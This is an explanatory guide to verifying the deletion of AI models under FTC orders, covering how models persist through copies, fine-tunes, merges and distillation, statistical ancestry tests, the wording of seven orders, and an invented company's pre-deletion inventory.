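# How to verify that an AI model ordered deleted is really gone

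## What a deletion order asks for and what can survive it

A deletion order is a legal order to destroy an AI model as well as the data behind it. Lawyers also call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, algorithmic destruction or model deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, issued the first one in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which it accused of using deception to harvest Facebook users' personal information. Later orders cover what the FTC calls "affected work product", meaning models or algorithms that a company developed, in whole or in part, with data it had no right to collect, keep or use. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls this a "no bad bytes" rule because it covers a model no matter how small the forbidden share of its training data was.

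A case from April 2026 gives an idea of what the public can see of a deletion. Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in Delaware, held about three million photos that the dating site OkCupid had given it in 2014 without the users' knowledge. After the FTC settled with OkCupid and Match Group, Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) and The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, both drawing on Reuters. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Both statements are the company's own, and anyone checking them would first have to settle whether they cover backups, for example, or a later product built from one of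 the deleted models.

### From data to weights

Many of the successful AI systems of recent years are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that pass signals to one another. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the signal counts. Training sets the weights. To build a program that reads handwritten digits, a developer feeds it images of digits, compares each guess with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the guesses are good. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, and Wilf-Townsend cites training costs in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the weights can largely reproduce the model's abilities without paying for the training.

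Once training ends, the program no longer consults the images, so the developer can erase all of them and the digit reader will work exactly as before. The developer also can't remove a single image from the weights, because training spreads its effect across them and mixes it with the effects of all the others. A database, by contrast, keeps each record in its own place. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can cleanly find and delete a single training example from a model's weights. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) rejects the idea of "just" deleting the data for much the same reason.

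Users can sometimes prompt a language model into printing passages of its training text word for word, so the weights can contain complete or nearly complete copies of parts of the data. A company that destroys the data but keeps the model may therefore still hold some of it.

The clean remedy is exact retraining, which means training a new model without the forbidden data, but this is often prohibitively expensive for large models. Achille and colleagues add that even a model retrained on the same data can behave differently enough to disrupt the systems around it. Many researchers therefore work on unlearning, which alters the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. The same problems give a company a reason to keep the old model.

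### How one model becomes many

The simplest way for a model to survive a deletion order is as a copy. Its weights are stored in ordinary files, which engineers copy to servers, backups and each other's machines.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in an adapter, a small add-on file that works only with the model it modifies. Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs, either by quantisation (rounding each weight to fewer bits) or by pruning (cutting parts out). A compressed model is a different file, so its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, no longer matches the original's, yet it remains much the same model. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the difference between models on a scale where 0 means the same weights and about 1.57 means no relation. Rounding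 a small language model's weights to 8 bits produced a difference of 0.020 from the original, and rounding to 4 bits produced a difference of 0.258.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, so the merged model has more than one parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier ancestry tests for identifying only one source, which gives wrong results when a model was produced by merging or by a series of fine-tunes.

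In distillation, a developer puts many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on the answers. This copies no weights, and the student may differ from the teacher in size and design. A customer or a rival can distill a model this way, because it requires only the ability to query the teacher.

In the broad sense, a descendant is any model made from another by altering its weights or by training on its outputs. Researchers differ on what counts. *Stemma* (2026) lists distillation among the changes that leave a model in its source's family. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines a derived model by operations on the base model, such as further training or quantisation, and contrasts it with a model trained independently from scratch. A student model trained from scratch on a teacher's answers fits neither of these two categories well.

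A model whose weights the public can download can have many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from it, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantisation, and only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own. These counts rely on relations that uploaders declared, and a third of all the models had no model card, the page that documents a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall released weights. A model that was never released probably has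 fewer derivatives to trace, but no public page lists them.

### Four meanings of "gone"

A company that reports a model gone may mean any of these:

- Copies: no copy of the model's files exists any more.
- Data: no surviving model learned from the forbidden data.
- Descent: no surviving model descends from the deleted one.
- Capability: the ability that the model had is gone.

One surviving file would refute the copies claim, and no search, however thorough, can prove it. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, asked whether someone who receives an encrypted message can prove to the sender that he has deleted it. For ordinary digital data he cannot, because a kept copy works as well as the original. A certificate can show at most that he deleted one copy, according to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020). Proof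 becomes possible if the message is sent as a quantum state. Such a state generally can't be copied, and the recipient must measure it to produce the certificate, which disturbs it. Work on such schemes continues, for example in *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026).

Certified-deletion schemes don't help with a model that a company trained itself. Broadbent and Islam compare their scheme to the return of a locked safe by someone who never had the safe and the key at the same time, but the company has had full access to the model since training ended. The claim that no copies remain has to rest on ordinary evidence of what people did with the files: inventories, access logs, and sworn statements backed by penalties for lying.

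The data claim can be false when the descent claim is true. If a company deletes its face recogniser and then trains a new one from scratch on the same photos, the new model doesn't descend from the old one, but it breaks the data claim. Distillation raises the opposite problem, since the student descends from the teacher but its training set contains only the teacher's answers. Achille and colleagues propose a "clean room" of this type, in which a model trained on the original data generates synthetic data, kept deliberately unlike the original, for training a second model. They suggest that the second model would then be free of the protected elements. It would still be a descendant, and whether a deletion order covers it depends on the order's wording. In their own trial, a flower classifier trained on synthetic images reached 52% accuracy, against 96% for one trained on the originals.

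Both claims are statistical questions, because an investigator usually has to infer a model's history from its present state. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared 32 models by the words they favoured in response to 250 fixed probes. Models trained separately on identical data overlapped more (0.48) than fine-tunes of a shared base (0.39), though a correction for vocabulary shrank the gap to 0.35 against 0.33. Unrelated models scored 0.22. Ritch compared weights instead, following two training runs of one small model, Pythia-410M, on nearly identical text. The runs ended 1.55 apart, close to the 1.57 between unrelated models. An investigator who relied on behaviour alone could therefore mistake shared data for descent, and one who relied on weights alone could clear a model that had trained on every forbidden record. Gulati and Wunder (2026) also point out in *Deletion You Can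 Check* that similar behaviour cannot by itself establish what data a model trained on.

The capability claim can be false even if no one has broken the law. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training set held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which the character appears. It can still draw him. Similarly, a company that deletes its face recogniser may train an equally good one on photos of people who agreed. If an ability returns shortly after a deletion, that may justify a closer look, but it doesn't prove a breach. The absence of the ability proves little either, because a filter can block certain answers without changing the model's weights.

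### What an investigator can see

Which of these claims an investigator can test depends on their access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels. A white-box investigator holds the weights, the training data and the records of how they were used. A grey-box investigator holds logs and other traces of a system in use. A black-box investigator can only observe inputs and outputs, and the paper's typical example is an outside regulator.

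Authors define "white-box" and "black-box" access differently. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access typically excludes the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for documents, source code and training data. It is safer to list what the investigator has access to, and to use "white-box" to mean only that she can inspect the weights and "black-box" to mean that she can only query the model.

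| Access | What the investigator holds | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Inventories, contracts, storage records, sworn statements | The copies claim, and leads on descendants |
| Queries | Answers to inputs of her choosing | Comparing behaviour, without telling inherited weights from imitation |
| Output probabilities | The probability the model gives to each possible next word | Measuring how expected a particular record is to the model |
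| Weights | The model file itself | Comparing weights directly with a kept copy of the deleted model |
| Training logs and data | The record of what went into each training run | The data claim, as far as the logs are genuine and complete |

In practice, investigators get only part of the evidence, such as weights without training data, or logs without the instructions a system was running under. If they test a model by querying it through a service, the provider can change the model without notice, and then nobody can repeat the test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes a useful compromise it calls "de facto white-box" access, in which the investigator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

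Most research on tracing models assumes easier conditions than a deletion case offers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* assumes that the tester owns the original model, has its weights, and can only query the suspect model. After a deletion, the original should no longer exist, and the party that last held it is the one under order. Unless somebody has kept a reference, such as a sealed copy or a set of recorded outputs, the regulator has nothing to compare a suspect model with. Checks on unlearning are also limited without a reference. Gulati and Wunder distinguish an auditor who sees only the released model from one who also has the version from before unlearning, and only the second can measure how the model's response to each record changed.

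### Reading a test result

Researchers have treated verifying deletion as a hypothesis-testing problem since at least 2020, when *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* showed how to calculate a user's confidence in a deletion, given the rate of false accusations she will accept.

An investigator has a test that scores, from 0 to 1, how closely a suspect model resembles the deleted one. Her null hypothesis, the innocent explanation she tries to rule out, is that the two are unrelated. She runs the test on 1,000 models she knows to be unrelated, and ten score 0.60 or more. If she flags every model that scores at least 0.60, her false-positive rate, the share of unrelated models she wrongly flags, is 1%. She also tests 100 known descendants, and 90 reach 0.60, so her detection rate is 90%. The suspect scores 0.72. Only three of the 1,000 unrelated models scored that high,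 so the p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true, is about 0.003.

The probability that the suspect is innocent differs from that figure because it also depends on how common descendants are among the models she tests. Suppose she screens 10,100 models, of which 100 are descendants. She can expect 90 correct flags and 100 false ones, so about 47% of her flags are correct. Gulati and Wunder make the same calculation for deleted records. The share of flags that are correct is πt / (πt + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of true targets, t is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

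A clean result can also be wrong, since ten of the 100 known descendants scored below 0.60. If the investigator thought a suspect was equally likely to be a descendant or not before testing it, a score below 0.60 still leaves a chance of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%, that the suspect is a descendant.

Published detection and false-positive rates for ancestry tests can rest on small samples. Ritch reports that six tests detected between 30% and 100% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%, on a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. One false alarm among 90 unrelated pairs would be a rate of 1.1%, so "1%" here means a threshold that no unrelated pair crossed. How often a test would wrongly flag unrelated models among thousands is still unknown.

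The cases known to be innocent must also resemble the suspect in everything except the property being tested. Gulati and Wunder retrained a small model without a chosen set of book passages, then used a membership test to compare those passages with others that the retraining had also left out. A sound comparison should have scored 0.5, meaning no difference, but this one scored 0.257. When they drew the comparison passages from the same pool as the chosen set, the score was 0.523.

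## What FTC orders require and what proof the FTC receives

An investigator has to know which models an order covers before choosing a test, and the definition of covered models changes from case to case. The wording developed over seven orders from 2019 to 2024. After the Cambridge Analytica case, the FTC required model deletion in 2021 from the photo-storage company Everalbum. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes a 2022 settlement over the children's app Kurbo as the first to apply the remedy under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

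The FTC decided the Cambridge Analytica case on an unopposed motion, and the other six companies agreed to their orders. As a result, nobody in these cases had to argue before a judge about what a phrase such as "in whole or in part" means, and an enforcer who relies on it may be the first to do so.

### Seven orders compared

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got its data from a personality quiz on Facebook. According to MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds*, 270,000 people downloaded the quiz app, and its maker gathered information about up to 87 million of their friends. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo-storage app, and developed face-recognition technology. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered Kurbo, a weight-management app. Edmodo ran a learning platform for schools. Ring, which Amazon owns, sells home security cameras, and its employees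 and contractors watched and labelled customers' videos. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition on its customers. The FTC alleged that Avast, which makes antivirus software, sold its users' browsing data to more than 100 third parties through a subsidiary, Jumpshot.

| Order | Models it covers | What is unusual in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | "Algorithms or equations" that originated in whole or in part from the Facebook data | Never uses the word "model" |
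| Everalbum, 2021 | Models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using biometric information from Ever's users | Includes data the company was allowed to keep |
| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | The same, using children's personal information collected through Kurbo | Everalbum's formula applied to children's data |
| Edmodo, 2023 | The same, using children's information collected without the consent of a parent or school | Data collected with consent does not count |
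| Ring, 2023 | Models developed in whole or in part from reviewing and annotating videos recorded before March 2018 | Only models that Ring has identified or could reasonably identify |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Models or algorithms derived in whole or in part from face-recognition photos and videos | Also covers any other data derived from them |
| Avast, 2024 | Models, algorithms and software related to the browsing data | For buyers of the data, includes tools built to analyse it |

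The Edmodo case has the narrowest definition of forbidden data. The order proposed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) excludes both information collected with consent and services that Edmodo provided to foreign governments. It still covers a model trained on a mix of permitted and forbidden records, but a verifier has to separate the records before testing for the forbidden ones. Edmodo had 60 days to destroy information from accounts for which it had not obtained consent. Late consent would probably let Edmodo keep the records but not the model, because the definition depends on how Edmodo originally collected the information.

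Ring's order gives the company the most ways to keep a model. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) covers only models "identified or reasonably identifiable by the Defendant" as having been developed from the annotated videos. A company that keeps careful training records can identify more of its models, so it has more to destroy than a company with poor records. The definition also excludes models that Ring trained on videos nobody had annotated. Ring may keep a covered model that is "technically infeasible" to delete if its chief executive identifies the model in a sworn statement and gives a reasonable explanation. The order gives no example of infeasibility, but a model built into cameras that customers already own might qualify.

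The Avast case has the widest wording. According to the FTC's summary, Jumpshot's customers had to be told to destroy models, algorithms or software "derived from or developed to analyze" the browsing data. The words "developed to analyze" cover a tool that a customer wrote for the data but never trained on it. A test for training data could not find such a tool, so an investigator would have to look for it in project documents and source code.

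The deadlines differ too. Cambridge Analytica had ten days from the order's effective date, which was 60 days after the company received the order. Everalbum, WW, Edmodo and Ring had 90 days to destroy their models, and Rite Aid had 45. An investigator should check which date the deadline runs from, since some orders count from the day the FTC issues them and others from an effective date or the day a court enters them.

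Only some of the orders require a company to seek deletion of data or models it has shared with others. Under the FTC's *Final Order*, Cambridge Analytica had to swear to the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom it had shared the Facebook data or information derived from it, but it did not have to ask them to delete anything. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Rite Aid gave the company 60 days to identify every third party that had received the photos, videos or models, send each one the complaint and the order, instruct it to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid then had ten days to pass each reply to the FTC. The replies need not be sworn, and a recipient that refuses to delete the material breaks no commitment of its own. Rite Aid also did not have to contact government entities, so the requirement does not cover any photos it gave to the police.

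The Everalbum, Edmodo and Ring orders do not require the companies to contact recipients. This matters most for Everalbum, whose business became selling face recognition to companies and governments. Its order requires it to destroy the covered models but does not mention copies that customers might hold.

### The Everalbum order, clause by clause

Everalbum's order is worth studying closely because the FTC published both the order and the company's account of how it complied. The order, which appears in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, binds Everalbum, its successors and assigns, its officers and employees, and anyone working in concert with them who has received notice of it.

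The deletion clause required Everalbum to destroy, within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Within 90 days, the company had to destroy the face embeddings of users who had not agreed to their creation, and all affected work product. A face embedding is a list of numbers computed from a picture of a face. Programs compare these lists to judge whether two pictures show the same person.

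The set of photos that made a model forbidden was larger than the set Everalbum had to delete. The definition of affected work product covers biometric information from any Ever user, including people who still had accounts or had agreed to face recognition. An investigator who tests models only for the photos of departed users would check only part of the forbidden data.

The deadlines make testing harder still. Most tests for training data need the original records, but Everalbum had to destroy some of the photos two months before the models. By the models' deadline, the FTC could no longer have used those photos to check for deletion unless someone had kept a copy. Ring similarly had 30 days to destroy the recordings and 90 to destroy the models.

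The FTC's complaint alleged that Everalbum had mixed millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets. The order covers models developed "in whole or in part" with users' data, so it applies whether Ever's photos were 90% of a training set or one picture in ten million.

The order does not define "model", "algorithm" or "developed", but some cases are still clear. If Everalbum fine-tuned a covered model on public photos, the result was still developed partly with Ever's photos, because they had shaped the weights it started from. It is less clear whether the order covers a student model trained on a covered model's answers, since Ever's photos influenced it only through those answers. It is also less clear whether the order covers a model that was trained entirely on other pictures but chosen because it scored best on Ever's photos. A lawyer could argue that choosing a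 model is part of developing it.

The consent agreement lets either side use the complaint to interpret the order in such an argument, but it bars any outside interpretation that would vary or contradict the order's terms. This restriction affects one of the few documents in which the FTC explains its wording, a letter of 6 May 2021 to the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. The group had asked for broader definitions, for instance to cover embeddings that record a range of likely values. The FTC (2021) answered that the existing text already covered them and finalised the order without changes. The letter is good evidence of the FTC's view, but the order's text has to support that view by itself.

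For each of the three deletions, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement under penalty of perjury, with the date and the signatory's name, title (if any) and signature. One accurate sentence would be enough, because the order doesn't require the statement to say how many models there were, what they were called, where the files were, or how anyone searched for copies or destroyed them.

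Edmodo had to give more detail about data. Its sworn statement had to describe how it sought consent and state how many accounts consented, declined or did not respond. But for models, it too only had to confirm the deletion.

The order let Everalbum keep material that a government agency asked it to keep or that a law, court order or other legal obligation required it to keep, including evidence in pending litigation. Everalbum had to describe the retained material in detail and name the agency or rule responsible. Once the obligation ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and also swear that it had done so. The FTC therefore learns far more about a model the company has kept than about one it has destroyed. The exception also gives the FTC a lawful way to have a reference preserved.

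Cambridge Analytica's order contains a similar exception, with a special provision for material held by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Edmodo's exception repeats Everalbum's almost word for word, and JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* describes one in the Kurbo order. The deletion clauses for Ring and Rite Aid make an exception only where deletion is "prohibited by law", and an agency's request to keep a model may not meet that condition.

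For ten years, Everalbum must create records, including all those needed to demonstrate compliance with each part of the order. It must also keep personnel records showing the name, contact details, job title and dates of service of each person whose work relates to the order, and the reason for leaving if they left. These could help an investigator find an engineer who remembers where backups were stored.

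The order requires Everalbum's successor to keep each record for only five years. The 90 days for destroying models ended in early August 2021, so the order stopped requiring the company to keep its deletion logs in August 2026, although the order lasts for twenty years, until 2041. An enforcer with doubts should ask for the logs early.

**Monitoring.** The FTC can request further sworn reports, or records to inspect and copy, in writing at any time, and the company must provide them within ten days. It can interview anyone affiliated with the company who agrees to talk, and that person may have a lawyer present. Its staff can pose as customers or suppliers, so they can buy the product and query it. Because the successor company sells only to businesses and governments, they would have to pose as a business or government customer.

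The order also preserves the FTC's compulsory powers under sections 9 and 20 of the FTC Act, which let it demand documents and testimony by subpoena or civil investigative demand. If the recipient refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. An investigator could use these powers to request the weights of a current model, training logs and storage records. The order does not require the FTC to make such requests, and it sets no schedule for them.

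Edmodo's order gives the FTC a stronger tool. The company must appear for depositions on 14 days' notice, and the government may use the federal courts' ordinary discovery rules without asking the judge first. Rule 34 lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample electronically stored information, which includes a model's weights. The government could therefore test a suspect model directly without first arguing that a model counts as a "record". Rule 45 allows subpoenas to outsiders such as a cloud-storage provider.

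### The proof that arrived

In its 2021 letter, the FTC promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report because of public interest in the deletion. The report came on 5 May 2022, after Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision. The chief executive, Doug Aley, signed the ten-page report under penalty of perjury.

The report reproduces each clause of the order and responds to it. The response to the deletion clause is one sentence stating that Paravision had submitted its written statements on time, "confirming it deleted the data required" under all three parts. The sentence uses the word "data" even for the part that concerns models, and it doesn't specify how many models Paravision destroyed or whether it had any left to destroy. The report doesn't reproduce the earlier statements, but it does attach more than thirty signed receipts from managers and other staff acknowledging that they had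 received a copy of the order.

Elsewhere in the report, Paravision stated that the technology it sells was not trained on any information collected through Ever. It said the training data came only from public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and pictures bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area who must obtain consent. These statements are only indirectly about the models ordered deleted. They still go further than the sentence on deletion, because they describe the training data of current products and someone could check them against training logs.

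But the assurance covers only the products Paravision sells, while the order also covers research models and old versions on a server. The assurance also addresses only what those products were trained on. A company could use its old face recogniser to label public photos, train a new one on those labels, and truthfully say that the new model had learned only from public photos. There is no sign that Paravision did this, but the report gives no way to rule it out.

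Paravision also wrote, a year after the order, that its technology ranked among the best in the world in the Face Recognition Vendor Tests, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. That is compatible with full compliance, since the order did not forbid face recognition. To remove an ability as well as a model, an order needs a separate clause like the one in Rite Aid's, which bans the company from using face recognition in its shops and on its websites for five years, whoever trained the system.

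None of these documents mentions the FTC testing a deletion. The deletion clauses don't require a test, and neither the 2021 letter nor Paravision's report refers to any inspection of models, storage or logs. The FTC may have made inquiries it did not publish. The public can check only that a company officer made a sworn statement, and when.

Ring's order shows how the FTC could require better proof of deletion. For twenty years, an independent assessor must examine the company's privacy and security programme, first for the initial year and then every two years. Ring must give the assessor access to its networks. The assessor must list the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each finding, and may not rely primarily on the assertions of Ring's managers. But these assessments do not cover the deletion of recordings and models, which is in a different clause. For that, the FTC accepts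 a sworn statement from the company, the kind of evidence the assessor may not primarily rely on. The order could have extended the assessor's task to the deletion with a sentence or two.

The WW order sets the usual 90-day deadline and requires the usual sworn statement, which *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes from the settlement. But JD Supra noted that nothing indicated whether the deletion clause applied to any algorithms, or which ones. A company that never trained a model on the data and a company that hid one could send the FTC the same confirmation.

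The evidence is weaker because, in most of the seven cases, the business that gathered the data was closed or insolvent by the time of the order or soon after it. Cambridge Analytica was in bankruptcy, and Ever shut down in September 2020, seven months before its order. Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before its settlement. Edmodo had ceased operations, according to Loeb & Loeb's *What EdTech Companies Can Learn from the FTC's Action Against Edmodo* (2023). Jumpshot closed in January 2020, more than four years before the June 2024 settlement, according to AVG's *Information Regarding Avast's Settlement with the FTC*. Staff may have left by the time of an order, and whoever bought a failed company's equipment may not know what is on it.

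The Edmodo order suspends a $6 million penalty on condition that the company's sworn financial statements are true. If Edmodo left out an asset or misstated its value, it owes the full amount. The suspension does not depend on whether Edmodo told the truth about destroying its models, although a false statement about that would still expose the company to the ordinary consequences of lying under oath and breaking a court order.

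### How Cambridge Analytica's earlier assurances turned out

Cambridge Analytica had assured Facebook that it had deleted the Facebook data before the FTC asked it to swear to this. Facebook learned in 2015 that Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher behind the quiz, had passed the data on. It removed his app and demanded that everyone who had received the data certify that they had destroyed it. Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and Christopher Wylie, a former employee, all certified that they had.

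On 16 March 2018 Paul Grewal, a deputy general counsel at Facebook, wrote that the company had received reports that, despite the certificates, some of the data still existed. *The New York Times* reported the next day that it had seen a set of the raw data. Alexander Tayler, Cambridge Analytica's acting chief executive, disagreed. He wrote that the company had deleted the raw data, searched its systems for derivatives, and done an internal audit before giving Facebook a certificate that covered data, derivatives and backups.

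The certificate Tayler describes was more thorough than the one-line confirmation that FTC orders require, but it still did not settle whether the data was gone. Facebook relied on it for about a year without checking for itself. When Facebook sent forensic auditors to Cambridge Analytica's London office in March 2018, they stood down at the request of the Information Commissioner's Office, which was seeking a warrant for its own search. A surviving copy of the data would not by itself prove that Cambridge Analytica lied, because several people had received copies and any of them might have kept one. A certificate should therefore come with a list of everyone who received a copy.

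The FTC's November 2019 order did require that list. It also required the company to hand over computer equipment and electronically stored information for copying, along with the passwords, and to give notice before abandoning its corporate records. The Everalbum, Edmodo and Ring orders do not require companies to hand over equipment and passwords. However, the 2019 clause covers material about the company's role and assets, and was not written to find models. Any search would also have taken place at a bankrupt company, more than a year after the dispute became public.

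### Clarifai's two assurances in 2026

The OkCupid photos raise the same problem with fewer safeguards. Clarifai's certification to the FTC covered only the photos, and the company gave its assurance about the models to Representative Trahan's office.

Under an order like Everalbum's, the company would have to give both assurances to one agency under oath, keep records to support them, and produce those records within ten days. A member of Congress can ask further questions and publicise the answers but has no order to enforce. The FTC could still use its general investigative powers if it had reason to doubt Clarifai.

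Clarifai's reference to models trained on the photos also leaves gaps. If the company read that phrase as the FTC does, it would include a model trained partly on the photos, but it might not include a later product that started from that model's weights. Clarifai had held the photos for twelve years, long enough to build several generations of products. It would help to know which models the company deleted, when it trained them, and what it built from them before April 2026.

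### Is the remedy out of proportion?

The FTC may not issue many more of these orders. In 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, described deletion as an "extreme" measure.

Wilf-Townsend objects that the "no bad bytes" rule can impose a loss vastly disproportionate to the wrong. A company that spent $100 million on training could lose the whole model over a few thousand photos that made no measurable difference to it. He also fears that the threat of deletion would discourage useful technology. He would keep the remedy but apply the tests courts use for other equitable remedies, including how culpable the company was, how the hardship of deletion compares with the harm it prevents, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

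Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, defended the strict rule with Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021), arguing that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from an algorithm built with it. A company that has to delete only the data keeps what it wanted the data for, so it still has an incentive to collect data illegally. Her colleague Rohit Chopra made a similar point about Everalbum, noting that earlier settlements had let companies keep technology that drew much of its value from ill-gotten data. In the Kurbo case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc* quotes the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, who listed destroying the algorithms alongside deleting the data and paying the fine.

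The amounts companies paid support Slaughter's argument. Everalbum paid no civil penalty because the FTC can't seek one for a first violation of section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, as the agency explained to the World Privacy Forum, which had complained about the lack of a penalty. WW paid $1.5 million and Ring $5.8 million. These sums would do little to deter a company whose model is worth hundreds of millions, and in Everalbum's case deletion was the main sanction the FTC could impose.

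Her argument is weaker when the forbidden data is a tiny part of a very large training set, because the company gained almost nothing from breaking the law and destroying the model mostly takes away what it built lawfully. Everalbum's case is different because the company used its users' photos directly to train the product it went on to sell. Wilf-Townsend's tests would probably have led to deletion there too. The two sides would disagree most about a general-purpose model trained on billions of documents, and none of the seven orders clearly involves one.

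The choice of rule also affects what an investigator has to prove. Under the strict rule, she needs to show only that some forbidden data went into the model, though a handful of records among billions may leave no detectable trace. A proportional rule would also require her to measure how much those records contributed. The most direct way is to compare the model with one produced by exact retraining, but for a large model that could cost as much as the remedy the proportional rule is meant to replace.

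## Before deletion: listing the copies and descendants and keeping a reference

An officer who swears that a model is gone can speak only for the copies she knows about. Before anyone erases a file, someone therefore has to list the model's copies and descendants, because the files and their logs are the best guide to what else exists. Someone also has to decide what to keep for reference, since most tests for a surviving model compare a suspect model with the deleted one.

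### An invented example

Calder is an invented company that runs an email service. It trained a language model with 7 billion weights to draft replies. At two bytes each, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB stick. The training set held 50 million documents, and 500,000 of them (1%) were private emails from users who had never agreed to this use. An FTC order with Everalbum's wording arrives on 1 March, so Calder has until 30 May to destroy every model it developed "in whole or in part" with those emails. Seven models matter:

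- The original: the model that Calder trained on the 50 million documents.
- The support version: the original after fine-tuning on 20,000 help-desk conversations that Calder was entitled to use.
- The phone copy: the original with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to 3.5 gigabytes.
- The merge: an average of the original's weights and the support version's, which engineers made to recover general skills that fine-tuning had weakened.
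- The student: a smaller model, with 1 billion weights, that Calder trained from scratch on 2 million of the original's answers.
- The insurer's copy: the original's files on the server of an insurance company that licensed them.
- The replacement: a new model that Calder trained from scratch in April. Calder says it left out all 500,000 emails.

### Freezing and listing

Calder must first stop its own systems from destroying evidence. Cloud storage can delete old logs and file versions on a schedule, and training software often keeps only the latest few checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights saved during a run. Someone has to switch off these routines on the first day. Engineers should also stop fine-tuning, converting or exporting any of the affected models, or the list will be out of date before they finish it.

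The second job is the list itself. No single record covers everything, so whoever compiles it has to work through several kinds.

| Item | Records that reveal it | Where it can escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Training job logs, which usually name the folder each run wrote to | Folders that engineers moved by hand |
| Backups | Backup schedules and storage snapshots | Personal drives and old laptops |
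| Deployed copies | The model registry (a company's catalogue of its model versions) and server settings | Demos and test servers that nobody registered |
| Compressed versions | The registry and the logs of conversion jobs | Conversions on a laptop |
| Adapters | Settings files, which normally name the model an adapter modifies | Email and chat attachments, since adapters are small |
| Merges | Scripts in the company's code repositories | Merging needs no training, so there is no training log |
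| Students | Training job logs for other models, and logs of who queried the original | Query logs that have expired |
| Customers' copies | Contracts, invoices and download logs | Trial copies that went out before anyone signed a contract |

The registry is a good place to start, but it lists only what people chose to register. Storage access logs are better evidence because the storage system writes them automatically, although some cloud services record who read a file only if the customer has turned that feature on. Suppose Calder's logs show 212 reads of the original's files: 190 by the servers that run the product, 15 by training jobs, 4 by the backup system and 3 by one engineer's laptop. Each of the 15 training jobs may have produced a descendant, so Calder has to match each job to a model on its list or explain why there isn't one. Calder also needs to interview the engineer about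 the three laptop reads, because the engineer may have checked a file's size or may have taken a copy home.

A company can make this work much easier years in advance by limiting where it keeps the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study of how states could check each other's compliance, concludes that the most promising way to let an outsider know every use of a model is to keep the weights in a few monitored locations, with security that holds up even against the developer's own staff. A company that did this could list its copies in an afternoon. Calder let any engineer read the files, so it has to reconstruct two years of copying.

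The third job is to trace what left the company. The contract for the insurer's copy gives the recipient and the date, and the download log shows which version the insurer received. Calder should write to the insurer and ask for a signed list of the copies it holds and anything it built from them. Everalbum's order doesn't require such letters, but Rite Aid's does, and an investigator will want the recipients' names either way. Calder will have to rely on the insurer's honesty, because the insurer cannot prove that it kept no copy.

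If Calder had published the model, it would also need to record the page, the dates, the download count and any derivatives other people had declared.

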